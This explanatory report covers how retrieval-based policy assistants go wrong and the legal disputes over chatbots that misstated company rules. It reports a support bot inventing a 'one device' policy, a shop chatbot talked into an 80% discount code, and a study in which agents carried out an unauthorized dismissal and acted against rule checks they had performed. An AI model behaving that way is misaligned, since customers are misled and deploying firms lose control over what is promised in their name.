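# Keeping enterprise assistants faithful to the policy documents they retrieve

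## How a policy assistant answers, and where errors enter

A policy assistant is an AI system that answers questions or takes actions under an organization's written rules. Retailers use them for returns, employers for questions about leave and expenses, and public bodies for questions about taxes and benefits. Each is built on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives, one word fragment (a token) at a time. The training text may have included thousands of returns policies, but it seldom includes a particular shop's current policy. Most policy assistants therefore use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the organization's documents and passes what it finds to the model, which writes the answer from those passages. The answer should match the governing document, which is the current version of the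 document that settles the question. Sometimes it doesn't, and Air Canada had to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misstated a refund rule.

Suppose a customer bought a coat in a sale and, on day 20, asks the shop's assistant for a cash refund. Three clauses of the returns policy are relevant. Customers have 14 days to return an item. Sale items can be returned only for store credit. Neither limit applies to a faulty item, for which the shop refunds the price paid once a member of staff has confirmed the fault. The right answer therefore depends on whether the coat is faulty, which the customer has not said. The shop owes a cash refund if staff confirm a fault; otherwise it owes nothing, not even credit, because the 14 days have passed. A good assistant would ask whether the coat is faulty or explain both possibilities.

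### Preparing the documents

The first stage is indexing, which happens before the customer types anything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes how software converts web pages, PDFs and tables into clean text, keeps headings and dates as labels, and cuts the text into passages that usually overlap slightly. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for public guidance, filters pages by their labels before any search to favour authoritative and up-to-date ones, then splits each page along its headings, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026).

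The filtering matters because one outdated page can make the refund answer wrong. Suppose the shop used to allow refunds for 30 days and nobody took the old page down. That page covers the same subject in similar words, so a search may rank it as high as the new one. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (Mathur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a collection of 947 AI policy documents. When the collection lacked a recent policy, the search often returned related but outdated documents, and the model wrote confident, wrong answers from them.

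Cutting the text into passages can also separate a clause from the context it needs. If the cut falls just before the shop's third clause, the next passage begins "Neither limit applies to a faulty item", with no mention of sales, refunds or 14 days. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that was asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons and missed the passage with the answer because that passage referred only to "the country". An automatic classifier attributed 207 of the system's 832 wrong answers on one English-language test set to this kind of lost context.

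### Finding the clause

Software can search the passages by meaning or by wording. To search by meaning, an embedding model (a smaller neural network) turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When the customer asks a question, the same network turns the question into a vector $q$, and the software ranks each passage vector $d$ by cosine similarity:

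$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

The value approaches 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

Keyword search matches the words themselves. Its standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for every query word that a passage contains, giving less credit for each repetition and for matches in longer passages. Rare words count for more. A word's basic weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the total number of passages and the number that contain the word. If the shop has 1,000 passages, of which 200 contain "refund" and 2 contain "zip", then "refund" has a weight of about 1.6 and "zip" about 6.2.

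Keyword search works well for codes, numbers and exact terms. Vector search is better at matching different words with similar meanings, such as a customer's "money back" and the policy's "refund". Hybrid systems run both and merge the two rankings. Vector search is the common default, but it is not always the better choice. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of model and surrounding software. When search results went straight into the model's input, all ten answered more questions correctly with plain text matching than with vector search. The widest gap was 86.2% against 62.9%. But the 116 test questions were about long chat histories rather than policy documents, and when the software wrote the results to a file instead, vector search did better in five of the ten combinations.

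In the refund case, the search is most likely to miss the exception. The customer didn't mention a fault, so the clause on faulty items has little in common with the question in wording or meaning, and pages about sale prices and payment methods rank above it. Better embeddings may not fix this. *Policy Central* (2026), which describes a system that looks for contradictions among police rules, concludes that conflict between rules is a logical relation rather than a similarity, and that its search-then-judge method had a performance ceiling that no change of search model or judge raised. The relation between an exception and its rule is much the same. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) also derives a mathematical limit: the length of the vectors restricts which sets of passages can rank at the top together, and the refund question needs a set of three clauses.

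Many systems add a reranking step, in which a slower model called a cross-encoder processes the question and one candidate passage together and scores the pair. This is practical only for a short list. NatWest's internal assistant, as described in *From RAG to Riches*, then drops every passage below a minimum score. Maharjan and Yadav (2026), in *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking*, tested reranking on policy documents from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, fetching ten passages and keeping the best three. Faithfulness, the degree to which the documents support an answer, averaged 0.35 with no documents, 0.62 with plain vector search and 0.80 with reranking. The test used only ten questions and one small model, and results varied widely by question. Reranking raised the score on one question from 0 to 0.80 but lowered it on three others, in one case from 0.71 to 0.29. A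 reranker can discard the fault clause, just as the initial search can miss it.

Newer assistants often let the model run its own searches. It might retrieve the 14-day clause, then search for "exceptions to return period". Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* on two collections of hard search tasks. The ranking of the top ten results improved by 8.7 points on a 100-point scale (nDCG@10) over a single vector search with the same embeddings. However, each query took 107 seconds instead of 0.67, which is a long wait for someone asking about a return.

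### Writing the answer

A program now combines the standing instructions, the remaining passages, the conversation so far and the question into the prompt, which is the full text that the model receives. GOV.UK Chat sends each passage with its page description and the headings above it, which restores some of the context that splitting removes.

Even with all three clauses in the prompt, the model can get the answer wrong. One cause is its prior, meaning what it would answer from training alone. Thirty-day return periods are common in retail, so the model may answer "30 days" even though the period in the passage is 14. Leung and colleagues attributed only 4 of their 832 errors to reliance on training, but their questions were so specific to the test documents that the model was unlikely to have any prior about them. It is more likely to have one about a returns policy. Far more of their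 errors, 178, were misreadings of passages that the model did have.

Models are known to misread exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a test of rules with nested "unless" clauses, describes a pattern it calls "exemption anchoring", in which the main route to a benefit fails and the model doesn't evaluate the alternative routes separately. Here the model would compare day 20 with day 14, refuse, and never check whether the coat is faulty. *SafePyramid* (2026), which tests whether models can apply written policies to conversations, found that the opposite mistake was also common, with models applying an exception because of one phrase that looked related to it. For example, a model might treat the coat as faulty because the customer complains that its colour is "wrong", when the customer may simply dislike it.

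The assistant then attaches citations, which few customers will check. A cited page may not support the sentence it is attached to. For example, the refund answer might correctly state that faulty sale items qualify for a cash refund but link to the page on sale prices, which doesn't mention faults.

### Acting on the answer

Some assistants also change records. The model writes a structured request, such as "refund order 4471, 80 dollars, to card", and ordinary software carries it out. If the model misreads the policy, the software can issue a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

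An assistant can break a policy that it has read correctly. For example, it might issue a refund because a note on the order reads "manager says refund this one", even though the note's writer has no power to approve refunds. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested agents that work under long company handbooks. In one task, the handbook allowed only two named members of the human resources department to give notice of a dismissal. The request came from someone else, so the agent should have held it and escalated. In every trial that the researchers examined, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carried out the whole dismissal, including cutting off access and announcing the departure to colleagues. The researchers also found that agents frequently perform the check that a rule requires and then act against its result. In the refund example, that would mean looking up the purchase date, finding that it was 20 days ago and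 past the refund deadline, and paying anyway.

Errors can also enter, less noticeably, when one system hands a case to another. If one assistant summarizes the customer's message as "wants cash for sale coat, day 20" and drops the remark about a broken zip, the assistant that decides the refund will apply the rules correctly to incomplete facts. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls this "context collapse". Making each check more accurate does not help, because the missing fact is no longer there to check. The paper recommends keeping the original submission and deciding from that.

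### Faithful, correct, authorized

An answer is faithful if the documents supplied to the model support every claim in it, even if those documents are wrong. It is correct if it matches the governing document as it applies to the case. A statement or action is authorized if the organization has approved it or given the assistant the power to make it. An answer can easily meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

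If the search returns only the old page with the 30-day return period, "you are still within the return period" is faithful to that page but incorrect. If the search returns nothing useful and the model answers from its training that a coat with no fault can't be returned after 14 days, the answer is correct but not faithful, and an answer produced the same way may be wrong for the next customer. If the zip has broken and the assistant pays a refund before anyone has confirmed the fault, it is right about what the customer is owed but has acted without authority. A manager with discretion may also approve a goodwill refund for a coat with no fault, in which case the payment is authorized even though no clause required it.

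Omissions should be checked separately from faithfulness. "Sale items earn store credit only" is faithful to its clause, but it misleads a customer with a broken zip because it omits what applies to faulty items. The Government Digital Service scores its assistant separately on groundedness (whether responses strictly follow the retrieved content), factual accuracy and factual completeness, which seems right. An automatic check that compares an answer only with the supplied passages can detect unfaithfulness, but it cannot detect that the page was out of date.

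### Why not give the model everything?

Current models accept such long inputs that an assistant can often be given whole documents instead of searching them. The developer page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, enough for several thousand pages. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, compared full manuals in the prompt with vector search, using two small models and 162 safety questions about three machines. The models answered 73.1% of questions correctly with the full manuals and 65.4% with vector search, but the full manuals cost 26 times as much per question. More than a quarter of the answers failed even with every page present, although the grader wrongly marked down some sensible refusals. The researchers say that a long prompt leaves the model to select the evidence.

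Long inputs also used to make answers less accurate. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points across 26 models when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. The best models now largely avoid this loss, at least when finding text. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.3% at locating planted text in inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor.

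So the case for selection now rests less on models missing information in long prompts and more on cost and the need to establish which document governs. At OpenAI's listed prices, which double for inputs above 272,000 tokens, including a 900,000-token library in the prompt costs about $18 per question, or $1.80 if the provider's cache already holds the text. A prompt of 8,400 tokens, the average for vector search in the safety-manual experiment, costs about 8 cents. A larger window also doesn't resolve conflicts between documents. If the prompt contains both the 30-day page and the 14-day page, the assistant still needs a way to determine which one applies, even if the model finds both.

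### How the errors add up

Small error rates multiply along the chain. As an illustration, with made-up figures, suppose the search finds the fault clause 90% of the time and the model, given the clause, applies it properly 95% of the time. Both steps succeed in

$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.855$$

or 85.5% of cases. The remaining 14.5% consists of 10 points in which the clause never arrived and 4.5 points in which the model had it and misapplied it. The distinction has practical weight. When the clause is missing, a cautious assistant can abstain, that is, decline to answer or pass the customer to a person; when the model misreads a clause it has, nothing looks amiss. Raising the search to 99% would lift the total to about 94%, whereas raising the reading to 99% would lift it only to about 89%.

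Errors from different stages are harder to separate in real systems, because a poor passage also makes a misreading more likely. Leung and colleagues used an automatic classifier to assign each of their 832 errors to the stage that caused it: 239 to splitting, 262 to search, 59 to reranking and 272 to writing. These counts are rough, because the classifier agreed with human annotators on the stage only 57.8% of the time. When the researchers improved the splitting and passed more passages to the model, total errors fell to 534, but writing errors did not fall (288, against 272 before).

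Researchers need several kinds of evidence to learn how often each failure happens in practice and what prevents it. Incidents and rulings show which failures reached real customers and who bore the cost, but they give no error rate, because nobody counts the correct answers. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, for example by planting a document that contradicts what the model learned in training, or by removing the clause that governs a question to see whether the model declines to answer. Citation audits check whether the linked page supports the sentence. To test whole tasks, including changes to records, researchers build simulated workplaces and count the broken rules. Some of these simulations also separate search failures from reasoning failures. Safeguard trials compare an assistant with and without a protection such as a gate, which is ordinary program code that blocks an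 action until a written condition is met. Only measurements of assistants in use give the error rate on the questions people actually ask, and they require someone to work out the right answer to each question first.

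## Incidents and rulings: assistants that misstated company rules

Lawyers who write about chatbots and company rules usually start with *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a refund dispute between the airline and a passenger. The nine-page decision comes from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. It does not bind other courts, but it gives the facts and reasoning in enough detail for readers to check them.

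### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by filling in a refund form. But the words "bereavement fares" in that reply linked to a page on the airline's site where the policy excluded requests made after travel was complete.

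Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto that day and a return flight five days later, and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. The airline refused. In February 2023 one of its representatives admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, claimed 880 Canadian dollars.

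The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The company must owe the customer a duty of care, its statement must be untrue, inaccurate or misleading, and it must have made the statement negligently. The customer must have reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result. The duty arose from the ordinary relationship between a service provider and a consumer. On reliance, the tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not otherwise have flown last-minute at full fare, and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

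Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The phrase "a separate legal entity" is the tribunal's, although it is often attributed to Air Canada. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

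The tribunal had little evidence for its finding of negligence. The airline did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the decision does not examine how the chatbot was built or tested. The tribunal inferred a lack of reasonable care mainly from the wrong answer and from the airline's failure to explain why customers should have to double-check it. The law firm commentary *The emerging common law of chatbots* (DLA Piper, 2026) reads *Moffatt* and a later German ruling as signs that courts may in effect impose strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for what chatbots on a company's own website tell visitors.

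The tribunal intended the damages to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in without the false statement. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way, and the airline offered no other figure. With taxes and charges, the tribunal calculated a bereavement price of $979.48 for both flights. It subtracted that from the $1,630.36 it found Moffatt had paid and awarded $650.88. Its itemized figures add up to $969.48 for the bereavement price and $1,640.36 for the amount paid, so the award was $20 too low. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

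The decision does not establish that the chatbot used a language model. Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *A Word of Caution*, a note on the case by the Canadian law firm McMillan, points out that the chatbot may have matched keywords to pre-written replies, in which case the error could have come from an inaccurate or outdated script. *Moffatt* is therefore good evidence about who pays for a chatbot's wrong answer, but not about how language models come to give wrong answers.

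### Cursor's invented rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by Anysphere, found that it was logging them out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email signed "Sam". As eWeek quotes it, the email described "one device per subscription" as "a core security feature". The statement was false, and Anysphere itself said that an AI had written it.

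Cursor had no such rule, and Sam was a bot. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the story spread on Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News, followed by reports of users cancelling their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell wrote on Reddit that "we have no such policy", blamed a front-line AI support bot and apologized. He later traced the logouts to a security update. According to eWeek, the company refunded affected users and began labelling AI-written support replies.

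Air Canada's chatbot misstated an existing rule, whereas Cursor's bot invented one to explain a fault that a user had asked about. An honest answer would have been that the logouts were unexplained and that someone would look into them. The invented rule was believable because many software companies do limit the number of devices. Neither Goldman nor eWeek reports what documents the bot could search. It may have searched and found nothing, or it may never have searched, and these two problems would need different fixes.

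### A car offer and a discount code

Two disputes in 2026 concerned prices. In the first, Zack Giacomelli faced a large repair bill on a 2021 BMW X3 and asked whether BMW Toronto, which had sold him the car, would buy it back. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) retells the case from reporting by the Canadian broadcaster CBC. Someone called "Quinn" texted Giacomelli, asked about the car and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on it. The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot* adds that when he asked for $28,000, Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and proposed settling the matter at 3:30 that afternoon.

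A salesperson then called to say that Quinn was a chatbot, that the offer was an error and that the dealership would pay $20,000 at most. After CBC contacted the dealership, the dealership reinstated the $27,162.79 offer. The sales manager explained that, because of a human employee's miscommunication, the chatbot mistook the balance of Giacomelli's loan for the price the dealership was willing to pay. If so, no written policy was involved, and nothing checked the figure before it reached the customer.

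The second case is known only from a post that the owner of a small British business made on a Reddit legal-advice forum in February 2026, so all the facts come from one side. According to dev.ua, a Ukrainian news site that relayed the post, the shop's chatbot was meant to help visitors navigate the site and to take orders or contact details. One customer talked the chatbot into a 25% discount and then bargained for 80%, on an order worth about £8,000. Hinojosa's article on a Syracuse University law site, *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, adds that the persuasion reportedly took an hour and ended with the chatbot producing a coupon code.

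The shop's system did not accept the code. The customer paid a deposit anyway and typed the code into the order's comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue.

### When a statement becomes a contract

Misrepresentation law compensates people for losses they suffer by relying on a false statement. Giacomelli had not sold or paid anything when the dealership withdrew, so he had little loss to claim. He would have needed a contract to hold the dealership to its price, because a misrepresentation is not enforceable as a promise.

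*Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, published by Ontario's association of used-car dealers (UCDA), argues that there was no agreement. In contract law, a counteroffer rejects the original offer, and an offer can be withdrawn at any time before the other side accepts it. Giacomelli had made a counteroffer, and the salesperson withdrew the original offer soon afterwards. This argument leaves out Quinn's reply. A counteroffer is itself an offer, and replying "sounds reasonable" and then making an appointment to close the deal could amount to accepting it. A lawyer consulted by CBC thought it reasonable to believe that an agreement was in place. The association's other two points are harder for a customer to answer because they do not depend on who texted what. Ontario law requires a signed written contract for such a sale, and it requires the salesperson to register with the province's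 regulator, which only a human can do.

Even a clear acceptance binds a firm only if whoever gave it had actual or apparent authority. Actual authority is the power the firm has conferred, and neither chatbot was supposed to set prices. Apparent authority exists when the firm's own conduct would lead a reasonable customer to believe that its representative has the power in question. It therefore depends on the role in which the firm presented the chatbot, and the chatbot's claim that it can approve 80% off cannot alone create it.

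Hinojosa argues that courts should apply this doctrine to customer-service chatbots, since firms give them their branding and an official role, and customers cannot tell which of a chatbot's promises the firm has approved. The argument fits the car dealer's case well, because the dealer put a bot with a human name in charge of purchase enquiries and let it quote a figure, as people who answer such enquiries normally can. It fits the British shop's case poorly, because a helper that guides visitors around a website does not appear to have the authority to give an 80% discount, and the shop's system had already refused the code.

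A firm can also plead mistake. In common-law countries, a customer who knows, or plainly ought to know, that a stated price is an error generally cannot hold the other side to it. A firm cannot use this rule to escape a bargain it merely regrets. An 80% discount on an £8,000 order, extracted over an hour, should have looked wrong to anyone. The dealership offered Giacomelli about 36% more than it meant to pay. That is a large gap, but used-car valuations vary, and he had not been told what the dealership thought the car was worth. The only odd thing about the offer was that it matched his loan to the cent.

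### Consumer protection law

Consumer law allows claims that require neither a contract nor a customer who lost money. The clearest example is a judgment of the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, dated 12 May 2026 and published by the claimant, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW. The defendant, Aesthetify, sells cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, and neither holds a specialist qualification in plastic surgery.

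On 3 April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on Aesthetify's website three times, in different words, whether the two doctors were specialists and in what. It said yes each time but gave three different titles, two of which do not exist in German medicine. It ended each answer by offering an appointment.

Aesthetify told the court that a contractor had built the chatbot solely on the contents of a vector database, such as the company's web pages and frequently asked questions. The association did not accept this account, and the court did not need to settle the matter. But both sides agreed that the company's texts had never called the directors specialists. If Aesthetify's description is right, the chatbot was a retrieval system that invented a fact about its owner even though its documents were accurate. The website had at some point truthfully advertised that other doctors at the practice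 held specialist titles. The chatbot may have attributed those titles to the directors, although nobody tested that explanation.

The German Unfair Competition Act prohibits misleading commercial conduct that is likely to lead consumers into decisions they would not otherwise make. Aesthetify mainly argued that the answers were not its conduct, because the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities and no human had decided on any particular reply. The court disagreed and compared the chatbot to a program that assembles contracts from a user's entries, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already treated as the conduct of the business offering it. In both cases, people had decided to use the software in that form, even though nobody decided on the individual output.

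After the association complained, Aesthetify added an instruction to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word *Facharzt* (specialist), and a filter that suppressed the word in replies. The court also relied on this fix, which it took as proof that the company had been in control of the chatbot all along. The fix is crude, since such a filter would also suppress a true statement about a colleague who is a specialist, but it did stop the false claims.

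The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also ordered the company to pay the association €260 towards its costs, but awarded nothing to patients. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final as of June 2026, with permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Elsewhere the law is less settled. DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026. A 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still dispute causation, foreseeability and their share of the fault. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) write in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* that no reported case in South Africa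 has tested the question. The three lawyers expect the existing law of negligent misrepresentation and the Consumer Protection Act to make the company that deployed the chatbot liable.

### The Hangzhou ruling

In December 2025, a Chinese court refused to enforce a chatbot's promise. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, describes the case. A user, Mr. Liang, had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions. It gave him false information about a campus and did not correct it when he objected. It then told him that he would receive 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and suggested that he take his claim to the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

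The court dismissed the claim. An AI is not a legal person under Chinese law, so it could not make a binding promise of its own. The promise did not bind the provider either, because the chatbot was not its agent or messenger and there was no evidence that the provider had used it to convey a decision to pay compensation. The court added that Liang could not reasonably rely on such output because generated text is so uncertain. It applied a fault standard to the false information and found that the provider had taken reasonable care. Neither side appealed.

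Much of the reasoning in this ruling would not carry over to a dispute over a retailer's own returns assistant. The court stressed that a general-purpose chatbot receives unpredictable questions in large numbers and from every field, so its provider cannot check every answer for accuracy. A retailer's assistant answers questions about the retailer's own rules, which the retailer wrote and can check. The retailer also installed the assistant to tell customers what those rules are, whereas the Chinese provider had never set out to announce a compensation scheme. The court also considered that Liang had not suffered any actual harm.

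The Canadian and German decisions both treated the chatbot's words as the company's own, much like text on a web page, so neither had to settle whether software can be an agent.

### Disclaimers, links and persistent customers

Firms most often defend themselves by pointing to a warning that the assistant may be wrong. The Hangzhou court gave weight to the notices on the chatbot's welcome page, in its user agreement and in its interface. German courts have been less receptive. Aesthetify argued that the public knows AI makes mistakes, and lost on every point. Later the same month, a regional court in Munich held a search engine's operator liable for false statements about businesses in its AI-written overviews (LG München I, 2026). The court classed the overviews as the operator's own content. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, report that the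 operator, Google, had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly, and that the court rejected both arguments. McMillan still advises companies to post disclaimers but cautions that these may not fully protect them.

A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" deserves little weight when the assistant is the firm's official source of answers. Customers cannot tell from it which answer is wrong, and those who took it seriously would have to look up every answer, which makes the assistant pointless. A specific notice, such as "This assistant cannot agree discounts; the price at checkout is final", deserves more weight because customers learn the limits of the assistant's authority before they bargain with it. It would also make a later claim of apparent authority much weaker.

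Air Canada's best argument was that the chatbot's wrong answer included a link to the correct rule. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why its "Bereavement travel" page was inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot. That reply depends partly on how poorly the airline argued. A better-prepared company could say that a page setting out the policy obviously outranks a chatbot's summary of it, especially if the chat window says so. The airline also relied on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never submitted the relevant text, so the tribunal held that it had not proved a contractual defence. *Moffatt* therefore does not decide whether a clause giving written policy priority over chatbot answers would protect a company. A customer could object to such a clause on the grounds that the company itself gave them the wrong answer just as they were deciding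 whether to buy.

Firms have their strongest case against customers who steer the assistant towards the answer they want. The British customer pressed the chatbot until it offered a different price, and he was not misled about what the shop charged. Even Hinojosa, who wants firms to honour their chatbots' promises, accepts that the customer's actions made that dispute easier to resolve. But this defence should not cover everyone who bargains. Giacomelli asked for more money, as sellers of used cars do, and he did not know that he was dealing with software.

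These arguments reflect a disagreement about who should bear the cost of errors that careful firms cannot eliminate. The Hangzhou court reasoned that liability without fault would overburden providers of generative AI and hold back innovation. Hinojosa replies that the firm chooses to deploy the chatbot and is best placed to prevent the harm. Schneier and Sanders go further and accept that some uses of AI may become unprofitable if companies are held responsible for them. Hinojosa's position is more convincing when a firm is answering questions about its own rules, because the firm, unlike the customer, can test the assistant against those rules.

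### How cases come to light

These cases show that customers have acted on false statements from company chatbots. Some of the costs to the companies are known: $812.02 for Air Canada, and about $7,000 more than BMW Toronto had meant to pay. The causes are less well established, because the explanation of the loan balance comes from the dealership itself and no outsider published an examination of the system in any of the cases.

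These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, and they aren't a representative sample, because each became public through an unusual event. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued the airline for months without a lawyer. Cursor's customers were programmers who could compare experiences on busy forums. Giacomelli's story reached a national broadcaster, the British owner asked strangers for legal advice, and a consumer association took Aesthetify to court. Many other disputes presumably end with a quiet refund. McMillan advises companies to consider settling chatbot cases out of court because a claim for so little money had made international news.

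Public databases of AI incidents do not correct for this, because they depend on the same publicity. The AI Incident Database's entry on Cursor, *Incident 1039*, rests on three press articles, one of which summarizes another. The OECD's incident monitor collects news reports automatically, and an AI wrote the summary in its entry on the Toronto dealership, *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026). A rise in such entries could mean more errors, more assistants in use or more interest from journalists.

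Wrong refusals are the errors most likely to stay hidden. Customers learn that a generous promise was false when the company declines to keep it, but if an assistant wrongly tells a customer that a faulty coat can't be refunded, the customer may believe it and never complain. Finding wrong refusals requires someone to ask questions whose answers they already know, as journalists did with New York City's MyCity chatbot.

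## Experiments that set a document against what the model already believes

Experimenters supply the documents a model receives, so they know what it was given, unlike the reporters who covered Cursor's support bot. Many have used that control to study one cause of wrong answers, the influence of the model's prior beliefs.

### Two ways to be wrong

Researchers first ask the model a question without a document and record its answer as the prior. They then ask again with a document that gives a different answer, and count how many replies match the document, the prior or neither. They call the disagreement between the document and the prior a knowledge conflict, a term that also covers two documents that contradict each other.

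The model can keep its prior when the document is right, or adopt the document when the document is wrong and the prior was right. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, call the first error rate prior bias and the second context bias. Write $r(q)$ for the model's answer to question $q$ alone, $r(q\mid c)$ for its answer with document $c$, and $a_c$ for the answer in the document. Then

$$\text{prior bias}=\Pr[\,r(q\mid c)=r(q)\ \mid\ c\text{ right},\ r(q)\text{ wrong}\,]$$

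$$\text{context bias}=\Pr[\,r(q\mid c)=a_c\ \mid\ c\text{ wrong},\ r(q)\text{ right}\,]$$

A firm should worry most about the first error. A model's prior might correct an encyclopedia's figure for the height of a mountain, but it can't improve on a passage from the governing returns policy, because the policy itself sets the return period. The second error requires a wrong passage, such as an outdated page, and the prior seldom helps there either. A model that rejects a shop's old 30-day page still can't work out that the new limit is 14 days.

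How much the second error matters depends on how often the documents are wrong. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, give a correct answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. If a share $\pi$ of the documents are right, any fixed way of handling conflicts has the expected score

$$S(\pi)=\pi\,S_{\text{right}}+(1-\pi)\,S_{\text{wrong}}$$

In their test on facts from Wikidata, with a Qwen model, methods that tend to follow the document scored 64 to 72 points out of 100 when it was right and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. Astute RAG, a method that starts from the model's memory, scored 40 and −8. Taking 68 and −65 as typical of the first group, the two approaches break even where

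$$68\pi-65(1-\pi)=40\pi-8(1-\pi)$$

which gives $\pi\approx0.67$. On these figures, following the document is the better policy once more than about two-thirds of the documents are right. A firm that keeps its policy library current should be well above that.

### From swapped names to altered numbers

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. They tested T5, a model that predates ChatGPT, and counted only questions that it had answered correctly from the original passage. Their main measure, the memorization ratio, compares the share of original answers $p_o$ with the share of substituted ones $p_s$ and ignores everything else:

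$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

T5 kept the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on one set of questions, and up to 75% after training on another set drawn from news stories. Larger versions kept it more often.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models rejected passages with swapped names because the swaps made them incoherent. Replacing Washington, D.C. with London in a passage about the American capital, for example, puts the Washington Monument in London. They instead had ChatGPT write fluent passages supporting the contrary answer. They measured how often a model kept its original answer over the contrary one, which they called the memorization ratio. When models saw two contrary passages and none supporting their original answer, the ratio was only 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. With one passage supporting each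 answer, the ratios rose to 43.0% and 65.4%. In a policy library, a forgotten page that happens to match common practice could similarly lead an assistant to keep its prior belief over the current policy.

ClashEval varied how far the document departed from the truth. Its 1,294 questions cover six subjects, including drug doses, sports records and recent news. Wu and colleagues multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and changed names from the nearly right to the absurd. When only the document was right, GPT-4o kept its prior in 4.1% of cases and gave some third answer in another 5.6%. When only the prior was right, it adopted the altered document in 60.8%. Across all six models, the first rate ranged from 4.1% to 7.4% and the second from 31.3% to 62.6%. (The paper's summary table shows half these values because it divides by the cases of both kinds together.)

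Models were less likely to adopt a document's value the further it was from their own answer. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. It accepted the correct figure of 30 mg when the document gave it, and also accepted a false figure of 45 mg, but it returned to 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

### Results on newer models

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models, all predating GPT-6 Astra, on 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film. The document was a single sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer. In one condition, the model received the sentence and the question together. In another, it first answered the question unaided, then received the sentence as a new source that disagreed. A separate run of 100 questions changed only the instruction, which told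 the model either to use only the document or to rely on its own knowledge. The table gives the share of replies that followed the document.

| Model | Sentence and question together | After the model had already answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
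| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
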